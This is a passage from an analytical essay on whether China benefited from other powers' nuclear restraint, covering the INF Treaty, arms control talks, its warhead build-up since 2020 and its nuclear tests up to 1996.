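China already had medium- and intermediate-range missiles in 1982, at 64 sites according to the Nautilus Institute. Most of the growth in its missile force came later, with the conventional build-up aimed at Taiwan. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate that China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles and that about 95 per cent of them would violate the INF Treaty if China were a party. His figures rested on American intelligence that outsiders can't check, and the 95 per cent may be too high, since some of China's short-range missiles fly less than 500 km, the treaty's lower limit.

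Geography makes these missiles far more useful to China than to the United States. From Chinese territory they can reach Taiwan, American bases in Japan and, at the longer ranges, Guam. An American missile with the same range has to be based on an island in the western Pacific or on an ally's soil to reach China. If China had joined the treaty, it would have had to destroy most of its missile force, while the United States, which had already scrapped its own missiles of this type, would have given up nothing more.

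China refused to give up the missiles banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty whenever the idea came up. In October 2007 the United States and Russia issued a joint statement at the United Nations inviting other countries to renounce these missiles, but China did not do so. Manning and colleagues had predicted in 2000 that China would refuse. They called missiles the central strength of the Chinese armed forces and the only means China then had of coercing or deterring others at a distance. In February 2019 Yang Jiechi, China's most senior diplomat, told the Munich Security Conference that China opposed widening the treaty because it built its missiles only for defence.

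The United States left the treaty that August. Its formal reason was that Russia had built a banned cruise missile. China's missiles were a second reason, and the United States immediately called for a new agreement that would include China. In its 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office blames the withdrawal for damaging global stability, while defending China's own missiles as necessary for a country with a vast territory and a volatile neighbourhood. China had benefited from the treaty's limits without being bound by them.

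Whether China *exploited* the treaty depends on whether the United States would otherwise have tried to counter the advantage China gained. The best evidence comes from after the treaty ended in 2019. In 2024 the American army took a launcher for missiles in the formerly banned range to the Philippines. According to the Arms Control Association, Washington justifies such deployments largely by China's lead in conventional long-range strike. The United States therefore did respond to some extent once the treaty ended, but it took five years and deployed very few launchers. While the treaty was in force, it could also hit the same targets from ships and aircraft.

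There is little sign that China built the missiles because the United States lacked them. China wanted a way to threaten Taiwan and the bases from which Americans would defend the island, and it would probably have wanted this more urgently if American missiles had been stationed nearby. China gained from the INF Treaty, but ending the treaty earlier would probably not have prevented the build-up.

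### The withdrawals of 1991

The largest cuts in short-range nuclear weapons came without a treaty. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads around the world. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar pledges, and Boris Yeltsin renewed them for Russia in January 1992.

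This is the clearest example of the superpowers matching each other's cuts, and it took eight days. Its weakness was that neither side could inspect the other. Russia withdrew and destroyed thousands of warheads, but American officials later accused it of not completing the cuts and estimated in 2018 that it still had up to 2,000 short-range weapons.

China did not make a parallel pledge. As far as outsiders could tell, it had almost nothing to withdraw, since Lewis found no tactical nuclear weapons in its force and China says it has never stationed nuclear weapons abroad. The American withdrawals did remove nuclear weapons from South Korea, a few hundred kilometres from China's coast. Four years later, China still listed further cuts among its conditions. It wanted the two superpowers to abandon the tactical weapons they had kept and the United States to bring all its nuclear weapons home.

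In these years China offered promises about how it would use nuclear weapons. In January 1994 it sent the other four nuclear powers a draft treaty on mutual no first use. Later that year, China and Russia agreed not to use nuclear weapons first against each other or aim long-range ones at each other. When President Clinton visited in 1998, China pressed him for a similar no-first-use agreement, but he agreed only that the two countries would stop targeting each other. Each side kept proposing restraint that was easy for itself. China's promises did not require it to give up any weapons, and nobody could verify them, since a crew can re-aim a missile within minutes. But the no-first-use treaty would have been a real sacrifice for the United States, which relies on the threat of first use to protect its allies.

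### Three-way talks and the end of New START

After leaving the INF Treaty, the first Trump administration pressed for a single agreement covering American, Russian and Chinese weapons. China refused, saying the two largest powers had to cut first. In July 2020 Fu Cong, the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, told reporters that China would join the next day if the United States came down to China's level, but that he knew the United States would not do so.

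The Biden administration extended New START in 2021, which Beijing welcomed, and held one round of official arms control talks with China in 2023. Rust writes that the Americans wanted to reduce nuclear risks and "manage competition", while the Chinese wanted to discuss cooperation rather than competition. China suspended the talks the following year over Taiwan. When Trump returned to the idea of three-way reductions in August 2025, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it neither reasonable nor realistic.

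The white paper of November 2025 is China's fullest statement of nuclear policy in about twenty years. It again says that the countries with the largest arsenals bear "special and primary" responsibility, and that their cuts must be "verifiable, irreversible and legally-binding". As evidence of its own restraint, China says it has carried out fewer nuclear tests than any other recognised nuclear power and has closed weapons plants in Chongqing and Qinghai. The paper does not give the size of China's arsenal or a numerical threshold at which conditions would be ripe for China to join the cuts. The government argues that openness about intentions is the most important kind of transparency, and that its no-first-use pledge already provides it.

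Readers of the white paper disagree about how much it leaves open. The Arms Control Association regards the "special and primary" formula as a way of avoiding serious talks. Writers at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) think Beijing is more interested in evening out its deterrence relationship with the United States than in arms control. Rust is more hopeful in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (2025), suggesting that a China more confident of surviving a first strike may accept voluntary steps to reduce nuclear risks. It has taken small steps of this kind before. China has an agreement with Russia to give notice of missile launches, and it warned several countries before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. These steps lower the risk of a misunderstanding but do not limit weapons.

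Since New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it, China's condition for joining the cuts has been further from being met than at any time since the early 1990s. China's growing arsenal gave American opponents of the treaty an argument against renewing limits that bound only the United States and Russia. But China did not directly cause the expiry, since Washington could have accepted Russia's offer of another year.

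### Free-rider or outsider?

American officials of both parties have read this record as a refusal to take part. Gallagher quotes General Frank Klotz, a senior nuclear official under President Obama, who thought China did not appear "the least bit interested" in formal talks on limiting its weapons. Judging by China's changing conditions, he was right about the talks. In more than forty years, China has never offered to limit its own warheads unless others first made much larger cuts.

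It is harder to show that China used the cuts to gain ground, because its stockpile barely grew while the US and Russian stockpiles shrank. Manning and colleagues reported in 2000 that China had been able for some time to put several warheads on each of its long-range missiles and had chosen not to. If China had been waiting for its rivals to disarm so that it could overtake them, adding those warheads would have been the expected first step.

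China was never bound by these agreements, as its defenders say. They also say that no state near its own level made comparable cuts, but they overlook Britain and France. Haynes, writing in 2018, found that over two decades Britain had cut its force by half and France by a third, and neither had made its cuts depend on anyone else's. Both had arsenals close to China's in size, so having a small arsenal cannot by itself explain why China would not reduce. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because Britain and France are US allies and could shrink their forces under American protection. China had no such protector, and the United States was its most likely opponent.

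The two readings therefore fit different weapons. Up to 2019, China was mostly an outsider to the warhead cuts, but it benefited from a ban on medium-range missiles, which it had not asked for and would not join. The difference arose because China had little use for thousands of warheads but needed missiles that could reach Taiwan and the American bases around it.

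## The growth of China's arsenal since 2020

In 2020 the Pentagon put China's nuclear stockpile in the low 200s, and by 2024 its estimate was over 600. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026. China's arsenal is probably growing faster than any other country's. For almost all of this period, a treaty capped the number of warheads the United States could deploy, so the charge that China exploits its rivals' restraint looks more plausible for these years than for the earlier decades of slow growth.

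### What China has built

In March 2020 China began building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite images to count 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin, 320 in all. The silos stand about three kilometres apart, so an attacker would need at least one warhead for each. China is also raising the number of silos for its older DF-5 missiles from 18 to 48. Together, the 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based missiles and equal about three-quarters of the American long-range missile force.

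Many of the silos may still be empty. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them, but Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies. American intelligence concluded in early 2024 that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work properly. That spring, covers appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably for repairs.

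China has expanded its other nuclear forces too. It has six missile submarines, each with 12 missiles, and has been replacing those missiles with the JL-3, which has a range of about 10,000 km. A submarine carrying the JL-3 can now hit the north-western United States from China's northern waters, but still not from the South China Sea. The air force regained its nuclear role around 2018 and now has about 20 bombers that can each carry a ballistic missile. China also has 300 launchers for the DF-26, up from 18 in 2018. The DF-26 has a range of about 4,000 km and can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead.

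The missiles in the new silos use solid fuel, so crews can launch them quickly. China has also put several early-warning satellites in orbit. The Pentagon thinks China wants to be able to fire its missiles after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads land. Kristensen and colleagues reply that the United States and Russia already have this ability, and that seeking it does not show that China has dropped its no-first-use pledge. China still appears to keep nearly all its warheads in storage. SIPRI estimates that perhaps 34 are with operational forces.

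### How outsiders count warheads

China publishes no figure, so analysts count the launchers they can see and assume how many warheads each type carries. These are the assumptions behind Kristensen and Korda's total:

| Weapon | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles for the three silo fields | 320 | 150 |
| Long-range missiles on trucks | 132 | 188 |
| DF-5 missiles in silos | 23 | 71 |
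| DF-26 missiles | 300 | 100 |
| Submarine missiles | 72 | 72 |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 |
| Stored for missiles not yet in service | | 19 |
| Total | 867 | 620 |

The least certain number is the 150 warheads for the silo fields. Working from the launchers they could see, Hans Kristensen and colleagues could reach the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Their estimate of 620 therefore depends partly on the Pentagon's figure and cannot confirm it, and the Pentagon rarely publishes its evidence. If China has made no warheads for the silos, its total is nearer 470. SIPRI's figure and the one in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists are not independent either, because Kristensen and Matt Korda lead the work on both.

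Past American forecasts were often far too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, over three times the actual number. In 1999 it forecast more than 460 by 2020, over twice the Pentagon's count for that year. Independent analysts have also made large corrections. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, once halved its estimate to about 200.

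Some critics now think the Pentagon's estimates are too low. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying that China had "outpaced every previous estimate". His remark fairly describes how quickly the Pentagon's figures rose after 2020, though the forecasts of 1984 and 1999 show that it is not literally true.

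The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues say this forecast seems simply to extend the growth rate of 2019 to 2023. China would have to add 95 warheads a year to get from 620 in January 2026 to 1,000 four years later, but SIPRI's estimates show an increase of only about 20 during 2025. One warhead in every new silo would bring the total to about 790. The rest would have to come from missiles with several warheads each, new submarines or more DF-26s.

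In 2022 the Pentagon also projected about 1,500 warheads by 2035, but it has left that figure out of its reports since 2023. An arsenal of 1,500 would be about 40 percent of the current American stockpile of about 3,700. Defense One's *How Big Will China's Nuclear Arsenal Get?* (2025) quotes President Trump saying China would be "even" within five or six years, but none of these forecasts supports that.

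### Plutonium and the limits on growth

China's supply of fissile material limits how far its arsenal can grow. A typical modern warhead uses plutonium in a core that explodes first and enriched uranium in a second stage that the core sets off. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have all declared that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons. China appears to have stopped at around the same time but has never declared it, so starting again would not break a promise.

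The figures below come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, in an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter.

| Country | Plutonium in or available for weapons (tonnes) | Military plutonium production stopped |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2.9 | 1991 |
| United States | 38.4 | 1988 |
| France | 6 | 1992 |
| Britain | 3.2 | 1995 |
| Russia | 88 | 2010 |

An agreement with the United States bars Russia from putting plutonium it made after 1994 into weapons. China has about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons, which it stopped making in 1987. Other research suggests that it stopped making weapon-grade plutonium in the mid-1980s, before the United States did. The dates are too uncertain to show that China stopped because its rivals did, and the lull in its military spending in those years is enough to explain why it stopped.

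Nobody outside China knows how much plutonium its warheads contain. If each needs three to four kilograms, which is plausible for a modern design, the panel's estimate of 2.9 tonnes is enough for about 725 to 970 warheads, including those China already has. That estimate could be wrong by 0.6 tonnes either way, which widens the range to about 575 to 1,170. Kristensen and colleagues think the stock might support about 1,000. At four kilograms each, the 620 existing warheads would contain about 2.5 tonnes, so a shortage of plutonium may be one reason growth has slowed.

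China could get new plutonium from two fast reactors it is building at Xiapu, on the coast of Fujian. Ordinary uranium turns into plutonium when it absorbs neutrons, and fast reactors have more neutrons to spare. Engineers can therefore surround the core with a blanket of uranium in which weapon-grade plutonium builds up. A reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium chemically from the used fuel. By some estimates, the two reactors could produce over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 80 to 110 warheads.

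China says the reactors are only for civilian use. Some experts consider them an extremely inefficient way to make plutonium for bombs, and other countries have had serious trouble running similar ones. The first began running at low power in mid-2023, but at the start of 2026 it was still unclear whether it was generating electricity. The Pentagon nevertheless expects China to use its civilian nuclear industry for warheads. China has added to the suspicion by no longer reporting its civilian plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which last received a declaration for 2016.

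On the same assumptions, 1,500 warheads would need 4.5 to 6 tonnes of plutonium, which is 1.6 to 3.1 tonnes more than China has. Both reactors together would take five to nine years to produce the difference. Unless China has another source, it could reach 1,500 by 2035 only if both reactors soon run well and most of their plutonium goes into weapons.

### Fear of a disarming strike

The most common explanation for the build-up is that China fears losing its ability to strike back. Missile defence particularly threatens a small nuclear force, because a rival that strikes first then has to stop only the few missiles that survive. Suppose China has 100 warheads that can reach the United States and an American first strike destroys 90 of them. The United States has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, so it could fire four at each of the remaining ten. If China had 400 warheads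 and lost the same share, 40 would survive, and the United States could fire four interceptors at only 11 of them.

Until 2002 the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between Washington and Moscow restricted missile defences. China was not a party but benefited because the treaty limited American interceptors. President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty to build a defence against small attackers such as North Korea. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a far larger shield, later named Golden Dome, which is meant to stop missiles from major powers too.

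The other threat comes from accurate conventional missiles, which had already led Chinese officers to question no first use. The silo fields are farther inland than almost all of China's other long-range missile bases and beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. The number of silos also helps. War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, calls them a potential "sponge" for enemy warheads, because an American plan to limit damage at home would have to target every one. At two warheads per silo, the three fields would absorb 640 warheads, or 41 per cent of the 1,550 that the United States could deploy under New START.

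Zhao (2024), a Chinese nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* that these threats are the main cause. He accepts that Chinese planners take them seriously. But China did not greatly expand its forces after Reagan announced his missile defence programme in 1983, or after the United States left the ABM Treaty. American improvements since then have been gradual, whereas China began building three silo fields at once. If missile defence were the main worry, decoys or manoeuvring missiles would be a cheaper response than hundreds of silos. Russia, which has the same worry, mostly developed new types of missile instead.

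Zhao acknowledges that Russia is not an ideal comparison, because it already had a large arsenal and was bound by New START. He also grants that silos may be useful against a disarming first strike. His case is therefore stronger against the claim that missile defence was the main cause of China's build-up than against the broader explanation that China feared its arsenal would not survive an attack.

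He also points out that shortly before outsiders discovered the silos, senior Chinese experts, some of them from the military, were still saying that the country's deterrent was largely credible. He adds that when the silos were discovered, state media claimed they were windmills, and Beijing did not blame American weapons, although it had every reason to if they were the cause.

The experts may have been surprised only because nobody consulted them. Beijing's silence is also hard to reconcile with Zhao's theory, since a government that builds weapons to impress a rival might be expected to show them off. He answers that Beijing denied the build-up to deflect pressure and gain time, confident that American intelligence would see it anyway.

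### An arsenal meant to change American minds

According to Zhao, Xi Jinping wants a larger arsenal mainly for its political effect. Xi came to power in 2012 expecting the United States to resist China more strongly as the gap in power between them narrowed. He seems to have reasoned that if China's rise looked unstoppable, Washington would stop trying to contain it and accept the Communist Party's rule and China's core interests. Xi regards nuclear weapons as one sign of China's strength, and he praised Russia for putting them first even when its economy was in decline.

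Zhao bases this on a series of instructions from Xi. In December 2012 Xi told the missile force to become "powerful", a word his predecessors had rarely used about it. He raised it to a full military service, the Rocket Force, in December 2015, and told it the next year to speed up its development. In March 2021, as relations with Washington worsened, he told the armed forces to "accelerate" building strategic deterrent systems, although the five-year plan the Party had proposed a few months earlier did not contain that word. Zhao thinks Xi's own policies alarmed Western governments, whose reaction then confirmed Xi's fears.

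Zhao's chronology puts the decision well before the silos, which fits the evidence better than the idea that China reacted suddenly to an American weapon. His account is weaker on motive, because Xi's phrases are as open to interpretation as Mao's were, and Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao also wanted a nuclear force that matched China's standing as a great power but built few warheads. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* reports on a 2026 essay in which Zhao notes that many senior Chinese officials and experts know little about the government's nuclear strategy. Outsiders have even less evidence of what Xi intends.

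### Leverage over Taiwan

A third possibility is that China wants more nuclear weapons for a war over Taiwan. Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* argues that Beijing wants to keep the United States from using its nuclear superiority to coerce China, especially over Taiwan. On this view, a stronger deterrent is compatible with a policy of no first use. The Biden administration warned in its 2022 review of nuclear policy that a larger arsenal could give China cover for military provocations against American allies. It is hard to tell from the weapons alone which account is right, because a force that protects China from American nuclear threats also makes it safer for China to start a conventional war.

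Smaller warheads would be better evidence of a plan for regional war. The Pentagon thinks that China is probably seeking weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, less than the Hiroshima bomb's, and that the DF-26 and the bombers' missiles would be well suited to carrying them. A desire to survive a first strike would not explain such weapons very well. But the silo fields, the largest part of the build-up, are for missiles that can reach the continental United States. Those missiles could help deter Washington from defending Taiwan, though they would also be useful in many other crises.

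### What the timing shows

Each explanation implies a different date for the start of the build-up.

| Explanation | When growth should have come | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | After 2002, and again after Golden Dome in 2025 | About 25 more warheads between 2005 and 2014; silo construction began in 2020 |
| Precise conventional weapons | Gradually from the 1990s | Gradual change to mobile missiles, then a sudden jump in silos |
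| Xi's political aims | After 2012, and faster as relations worsened | New orders from 2012, silos from 2020, an order to accelerate in 2021 |
| Taiwan | From the mid-1990s, when China began preparing for a possible war | Conventional missiles grew first, nuclear forces some twenty years later |
| Exploiting the cap on American warheads | From 2011 | Little growth for most of the decade |

Xi's political aims fit best, but the survivability explanation is stronger than the table suggests. Solid-fuel missiles took China decades to develop, and American defences were modest at first, so China could have taken a long time to respond after 2002. In a 2015 article, Cunningham and Fravel thought American advances might force China to expand its arsenal, and the expansion came within about five years. However, neither Golden Dome nor the first American interception of a long-range missile target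 from a ship can have caused the silos. China began digging them nearly five years before Trump ordered Golden Dome, and before the interception in November 2020.

These causes may have worked together. Kristensen and colleagues list probable reasons for the silos that include protection from a first strike, rivals' missile defences, the growth of rival arsenals and national prestige. They doubt that any single event was decisive. Fear that China's deterrent was vulnerable could explain why the armed forces wanted more missiles, and Xi's rise to power could explain why they finally got them.

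### Did China exploit the cap on American warheads?

China narrowed the gap with the United States while New START was in force. In 2017 the United States had about 15 warheads in its stockpile for every Chinese one, and by January 2026 it had six. The treaty stopped Washington from responding by deploying more long-range warheads, although the United States had about 1,900 warheads of all kinds in storage. The treaty's cap also made China's new silos more valuable, because the 640 warheads needed to attack them would have come out of a fixed total.

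If New START's cap gave China an opportunity, China was slow to take it. Its arsenal barely grew for most of the treaty's first nine years. The treaty also left the United States free to improve its missile defences and the accuracy of its weapons, which Chinese planners say they fear. Washington could have withdrawn, but it extended the treaty in February 2021, a few months before outside researchers revealed China's silo fields. New START expired only in February 2026, so it is too early to tell how many more warheads the United States would have deployed without it.

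Most likely, China benefited from the cap, but the cap did not cause its expansion. China had kept its arsenal small for its own reasons, which became less persuasive under Xi. It was not matching the superpowers' restraint, because it expanded while they were still observing their limits.

### Could American restraint slow the build-up?

*China's misunderstood nuclear expansion* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) argues that American strategy is fuelling the growth of China's arsenal and that Washington has misunderstood that growth. It describes a security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes to protect itself make the other feel less safe. If this is right, American restraint could slow the build-up.

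American missile defences could give China a reason to build more warheads. Suppose one Chinese warhead in ten would survive a first strike, and China wants ten to reach the United States. It needs 100 warheads if there are no interceptors, and 210 if interceptors can stop 11. A limit on American interceptors would then remove the reason for the extra 110, as long as China wanted only to be sure of striking back.

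Zhao's account suggests a less hopeful outcome. If Xi believes that the United States will try to contain China whatever it does, American restraint on weapons will not reassure him. It might even encourage him, because many Chinese experts already credit their country's growing military power for other governments' more accommodating behaviour, and a concession from Washington could look like further proof. Zhao does not conclude that the United States should build more weapons in reply, and he warns that some countermeasures could deepen China's insecurity. Some American officials go further and say that China wants to match or surpass the United States, in which case American restraint would only help it do so. Kristensen and colleagues, however, find no evidence that the expansion will lead to parity.

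The history is inconclusive. China's arsenal was small while the ABM Treaty limited American defences, but it stayed small for more than a decade after the treaty ended. The cap on deployed warheads did not prevent the build-up, which supports the critics. However, the United States has accepted no limit on missile defence since 2002, so the restraint most likely to matter to China, if Fravel and his co-authors are right, has not been tried during the build-up.

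## Chinese nuclear tests while other powers had stopped, 1963 to 1996

Nuclear testing shows China's response to restraint more clearly than warhead totals do, because instruments abroad can detect and date a test. China twice carried out kinds of tests that its rivals had given up. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere. China, which had not yet built a bomb, tested there until 1980. Between 1990 and 1992 those three countries and France stopped all testing. China carried out nine tests from May 1992 to July 1996, then stopped too.

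### Tests in the air

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. They had tried to ban all tests but could not agree on inspections (Johnson 1996, *The CTBT and the 1997 NPT PrepCom*). Instead, they settled for a partial ban, with each country using its own intelligence to check on the others. The treaty did little to constrain them. The Soviet Union kept testing underground for another 27 years and the United States for 29.

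The treaty would have held China back much more, because China still had all its testing to do and underground tests take more preparation. *Chinese Nuclear Testing and Warhead Development* (Medalia 1997), a study for members of Congress, reports that American crews needed six to eight weeks to dig a vertical shaft and up to a year to dig the tunnels for a more elaborate test. France, which was also still building its nuclear force, refused to sign too. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute in Washington, has published American documents on both countries' defiance of the treaty.

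Six of China's first 21 tests certainly had yields of a megaton (a million tons of TNT) or more, the last of them in 1976. Its designers then concentrated on smaller warheads. President Carter offered Deng Xiaoping help with testing underground, which alarmed State Department officials, according to memos in Burr (2010), *The Test Ban Challenge*. After 1980 China tested only underground, and in 1986 it promised not to test in the atmosphere again. The promise looks like a late acceptance of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty's terms, though China never joined the treaty.

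The delay harmed people downwind. In a 2009 book, the Japanese professor Jun Takada estimated that fallout from the tests had killed at least 190,000 people. Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, thinks this figure is probably much too high, based on better estimates of the height of each explosion in a new technical history, Hui Zhang's *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (2025). The megaton bombs went off at about 2,000 metres or higher, too high to suck up the large amounts of soil that make fallout heavy.

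China's 30-month pause in testing from 1985 is harder to classify. It came at about the time of a Soviet moratorium, but the moratorium may have played no part. A change of leaders in Beijing had sidelined the neutron bomb's main backer, and the weapons scientists were reassessing their programme.

### How the other four stopped

| Country | Last test before its halt | How the halt came about |
|---|---|---|
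| Soviet Union | October 1990 | Mikhail Gorbachev declared a moratorium, which Russia kept |
| France | July 1991 | President Mitterrand suspended testing in April 1992, apparently to his military's surprise |
| Britain | November 1991 | It tested in Nevada, so the American halt stopped its tests too |
| United States | September 1992 | Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium |

No treaty required any of this, but the American halt depended on what other countries did. Graham's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the Origin of the Moratorium* describes the bargaining over the law that set this condition. The law halted testing for nine months, then allowed up to 15 tests over three years, most of them to try out safety devices. From 1996 it banned all tests unless "another nation" tested. An earlier draft had named Russia, but the sponsors broadened the wording as a concession to the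 White House, which opposed the law and hoped that a Chinese test would release it from the ban.

Thomas Graham was acting head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency when the Clinton administration had to decide whether to use the 15 tests. At first every other agency wanted to use them, but Graham argued that they had no real purpose because the armed forces did not want to buy the safety devices, which would have cost about $6 billion. Laboratory experts told the cabinet that the stockpile would stay safe and reliable for at least ten years without testing. On 3 July 1993 Clinton extended the moratorium for as long as no other nation tested. The United States was giving up little that its military wanted, and a single Chinese test would release it from the promise.

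### Nine tests in five years

| Date | Estimated yield | Where the other powers stood |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 1992 | 660 kilotons to 1 megaton | The United States was still testing |
| 25 September 1992 | Under 20 kilotons | Two days after the last American test |
| 5 October 1993 | Tens of kilotons | All four had stopped |
| 10 June 1994 | Tens of kilotons | All four had stopped, and talks on a full test ban had begun |
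| 7 October 1994 | 40 to 150 kilotons | As in June |
| 15 May 1995 | 40 to 150 kilotons | Less than three days after the conference that made the NPT permanent |
| 17 August 1995 | 20 to 80 kilotons | France had announced new tests but not begun them |
| 8 June 1996 | 20 to 80 kilotons | France had finished its tests |
| 29 July 1996 | 1 to 5 kilotons | The talks were in their last month |

The yields are outside estimates, which can differ widely. For the explosion of May 1992, the Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update* (1999) gives both the one megaton that newspapers reported and a respected group's estimate of 660 kilotons. Even the lower figure is more than four times the 150-kiloton limit that the United States and the Soviet Union had set for their own underground tests.

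Eight of the nine tests came after the last American test. They brought China's total to 45 by Medalia's count, which most sources accept, though Zhao gives 46.

American intelligence agencies thought the coming test ban had made China test faster. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence on Russian and Chinese Nuclear Testing Activities, 1990-2000*, published a set of declassified reports. One from February 1993 found that China planned to speed up its testing, and connected this with growing international pressure for a full ban in 1996. A joint CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency paper from September 1994 was titled *Racing Against a Comprehensive Test Ban*. Censors have removed most of it, so outsiders can't check its evidence.

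The test dates support the claim only modestly. China carried out 36 tests in the 28 years to 1991, or about 1.3 a year, and nine in the next five years, or 1.8 a year. Medalia notes that the later rate was well within China's historical range. The increase stands out mainly because China had tested unusually little in the 1980s.

### Small warheads for mobile missiles

China tested mainly to make its warheads smaller. Kulacki (2025) explains in *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* that the existing ones were too large and heavy for the road-mobile long-range missile China was developing. Lighter warheads also let a missile fly farther or carry several at once.

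The first stage of a modern warhead, the primary, is a hollow metal shell that chemical explosives crush until it explodes. Designers can make the primary much lighter by boosting it, which means putting deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, inside the shell. The heat makes the gases fuse and release a burst of neutrons, which splits far more of the metal.

Zhang's history examines the purpose of each test and identifies two boosted designs from these years. Schneider (2026), in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability*, gives the details from the book:

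| Warhead | Weight | Yield | Intended missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| "535", tested in 1992 | 210 kg | 425 kilotons | DF-31 |
| "5×5", developed from 1992 to 1996 | 95 kg | 95 kilotons | DF-41 |

Zhang calls the warhead the "5×5" because he does not know its Chinese name. Its oval primary takes up less room than a round one. Jeffrey Lewis had earlier estimated that the Chinese warheads of about 1990 weighed around 500 kilograms. By weight alone, a missile that could lift one of those could lift five of the new ones. Zhang rates the 5×5 as 90 per cent as efficient as the American W76, a submarine warhead. Schneider suspects that both Chinese designs owe much to stolen American secrets, which Zhang largely denies.

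The locations of the tests provide some independent evidence that China was using them to develop weapons. Medalia mapped China's underground tests and found that seven of nine in the 1990s were in the flat eastern part of Lop Nor, where China probably used vertical shafts. The United States mostly used shafts to develop weapons, and tunnels to study how an explosion damages equipment.

China also wanted safer warheads. In June 1993 its weapons scientists told American visitors that they were working on insensitive explosives, which are less likely to go off by accident. According to the Natural Resources Defense Council's record of the meeting, *The Comprehensive Test Ban* (1993), they said they needed only a few more tests and did not want to go on testing indefinitely, but were unsure they could finish by 1996. In 1996 Beijing gave the safety of its weapons as the reason for its last test.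 Safety was probably not the only reason, since a Chinese designer called a test that year a great leap in making warheads smaller.

### Threats, aid cuts and French tests

By early September 1993 American intelligence was sure China was about to test. The president's senior advisers met to decide whether to drop the moratorium, and many officials feared they would. Graham recalls Defense Secretary Les Aspin saying, "Our policy should not be determined by what some people in Beijing do!" Everyone agreed with him. When China tested on 5 October, Clinton told the Energy Department to prepare to test the following year, but the United States never did.

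On this account, Washington made its threat a month after privately deciding not to carry it out. Graham had fought for the moratorium and may remember the meeting as more decisive than it was. Either way, the threat did not deter China. Its scientists had told the visitors in June that the United States, after a thousand tests, should stop whatever other countries did. An American return to testing might also have suited Beijing by giving it an excuse to continue testing for longer.

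Russia had attached a similar condition. One of President Yeltsin's advisers said in April 1993 that the Russian moratorium would last at least until another country tested, but Russia did not resume testing after China's test that October either. For three years, China's tests did not end the moratorium among the other countries.

In a May 1995 report, the CIA predicted that Japan would cut its grants to China over the latest nuclear test, under pressure from the public and the prime minister's coalition partners. After China tested again in August, Japan froze most of the grants in protest, but not its much larger loans. China tested twice more in 1996.

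France was the only one of the four to return to testing. In June 1994 Patricia Lewis, who ran a verification research centre in London, warned in the Los Angeles Times (1994) that China's latest test would strengthen French hardliners who wanted to resume testing. A year later the newly elected president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight tests in the Pacific, and France carried out six between September 1995 and January 1996. The announcement came soon after a Chinese test, but France had its own reasons. It had stalled the test-ban negotiations in 1994 to keep the option of testing open until the election, and it wanted to complete its programme before a ban. Johnson thinks the outcry over the French tests partly shielded China from criticism.

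France therefore joined the ban late, much as China did. It tested until it had what it wanted and then became one of the ban's more flexible supporters, although unlike China it had earlier stopped testing for four years.

### What China asked for in Geneva

On the day of its October 1993 test, China also promised to help conclude a test ban treaty by 1996. Negotiations opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva. The Chinese specialist Zou Yunhua wrote a report on them for CISAC, a Stanford research centre. CISAC's summary, *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, calls them the first important international negotiations in which China had great influence as a nuclear power. Zou describes the Chinese delegation as serious and responsible throughout.

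Johnson, who reported on the test-ban talks from Geneva, saw less commitment from China. It played a minor part for the first 18 months, and many of its proposals seemed to be placeholders. She suspected that Beijing had at first hoped the talks would collapse. The Acronym Institute (1996), which published her reports, explained that China did not want a treaty before 1996 because it wanted to keep testing. China did not engage fully with the details until early 1996, when its programme was nearly complete.

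#### How small an explosion to allow

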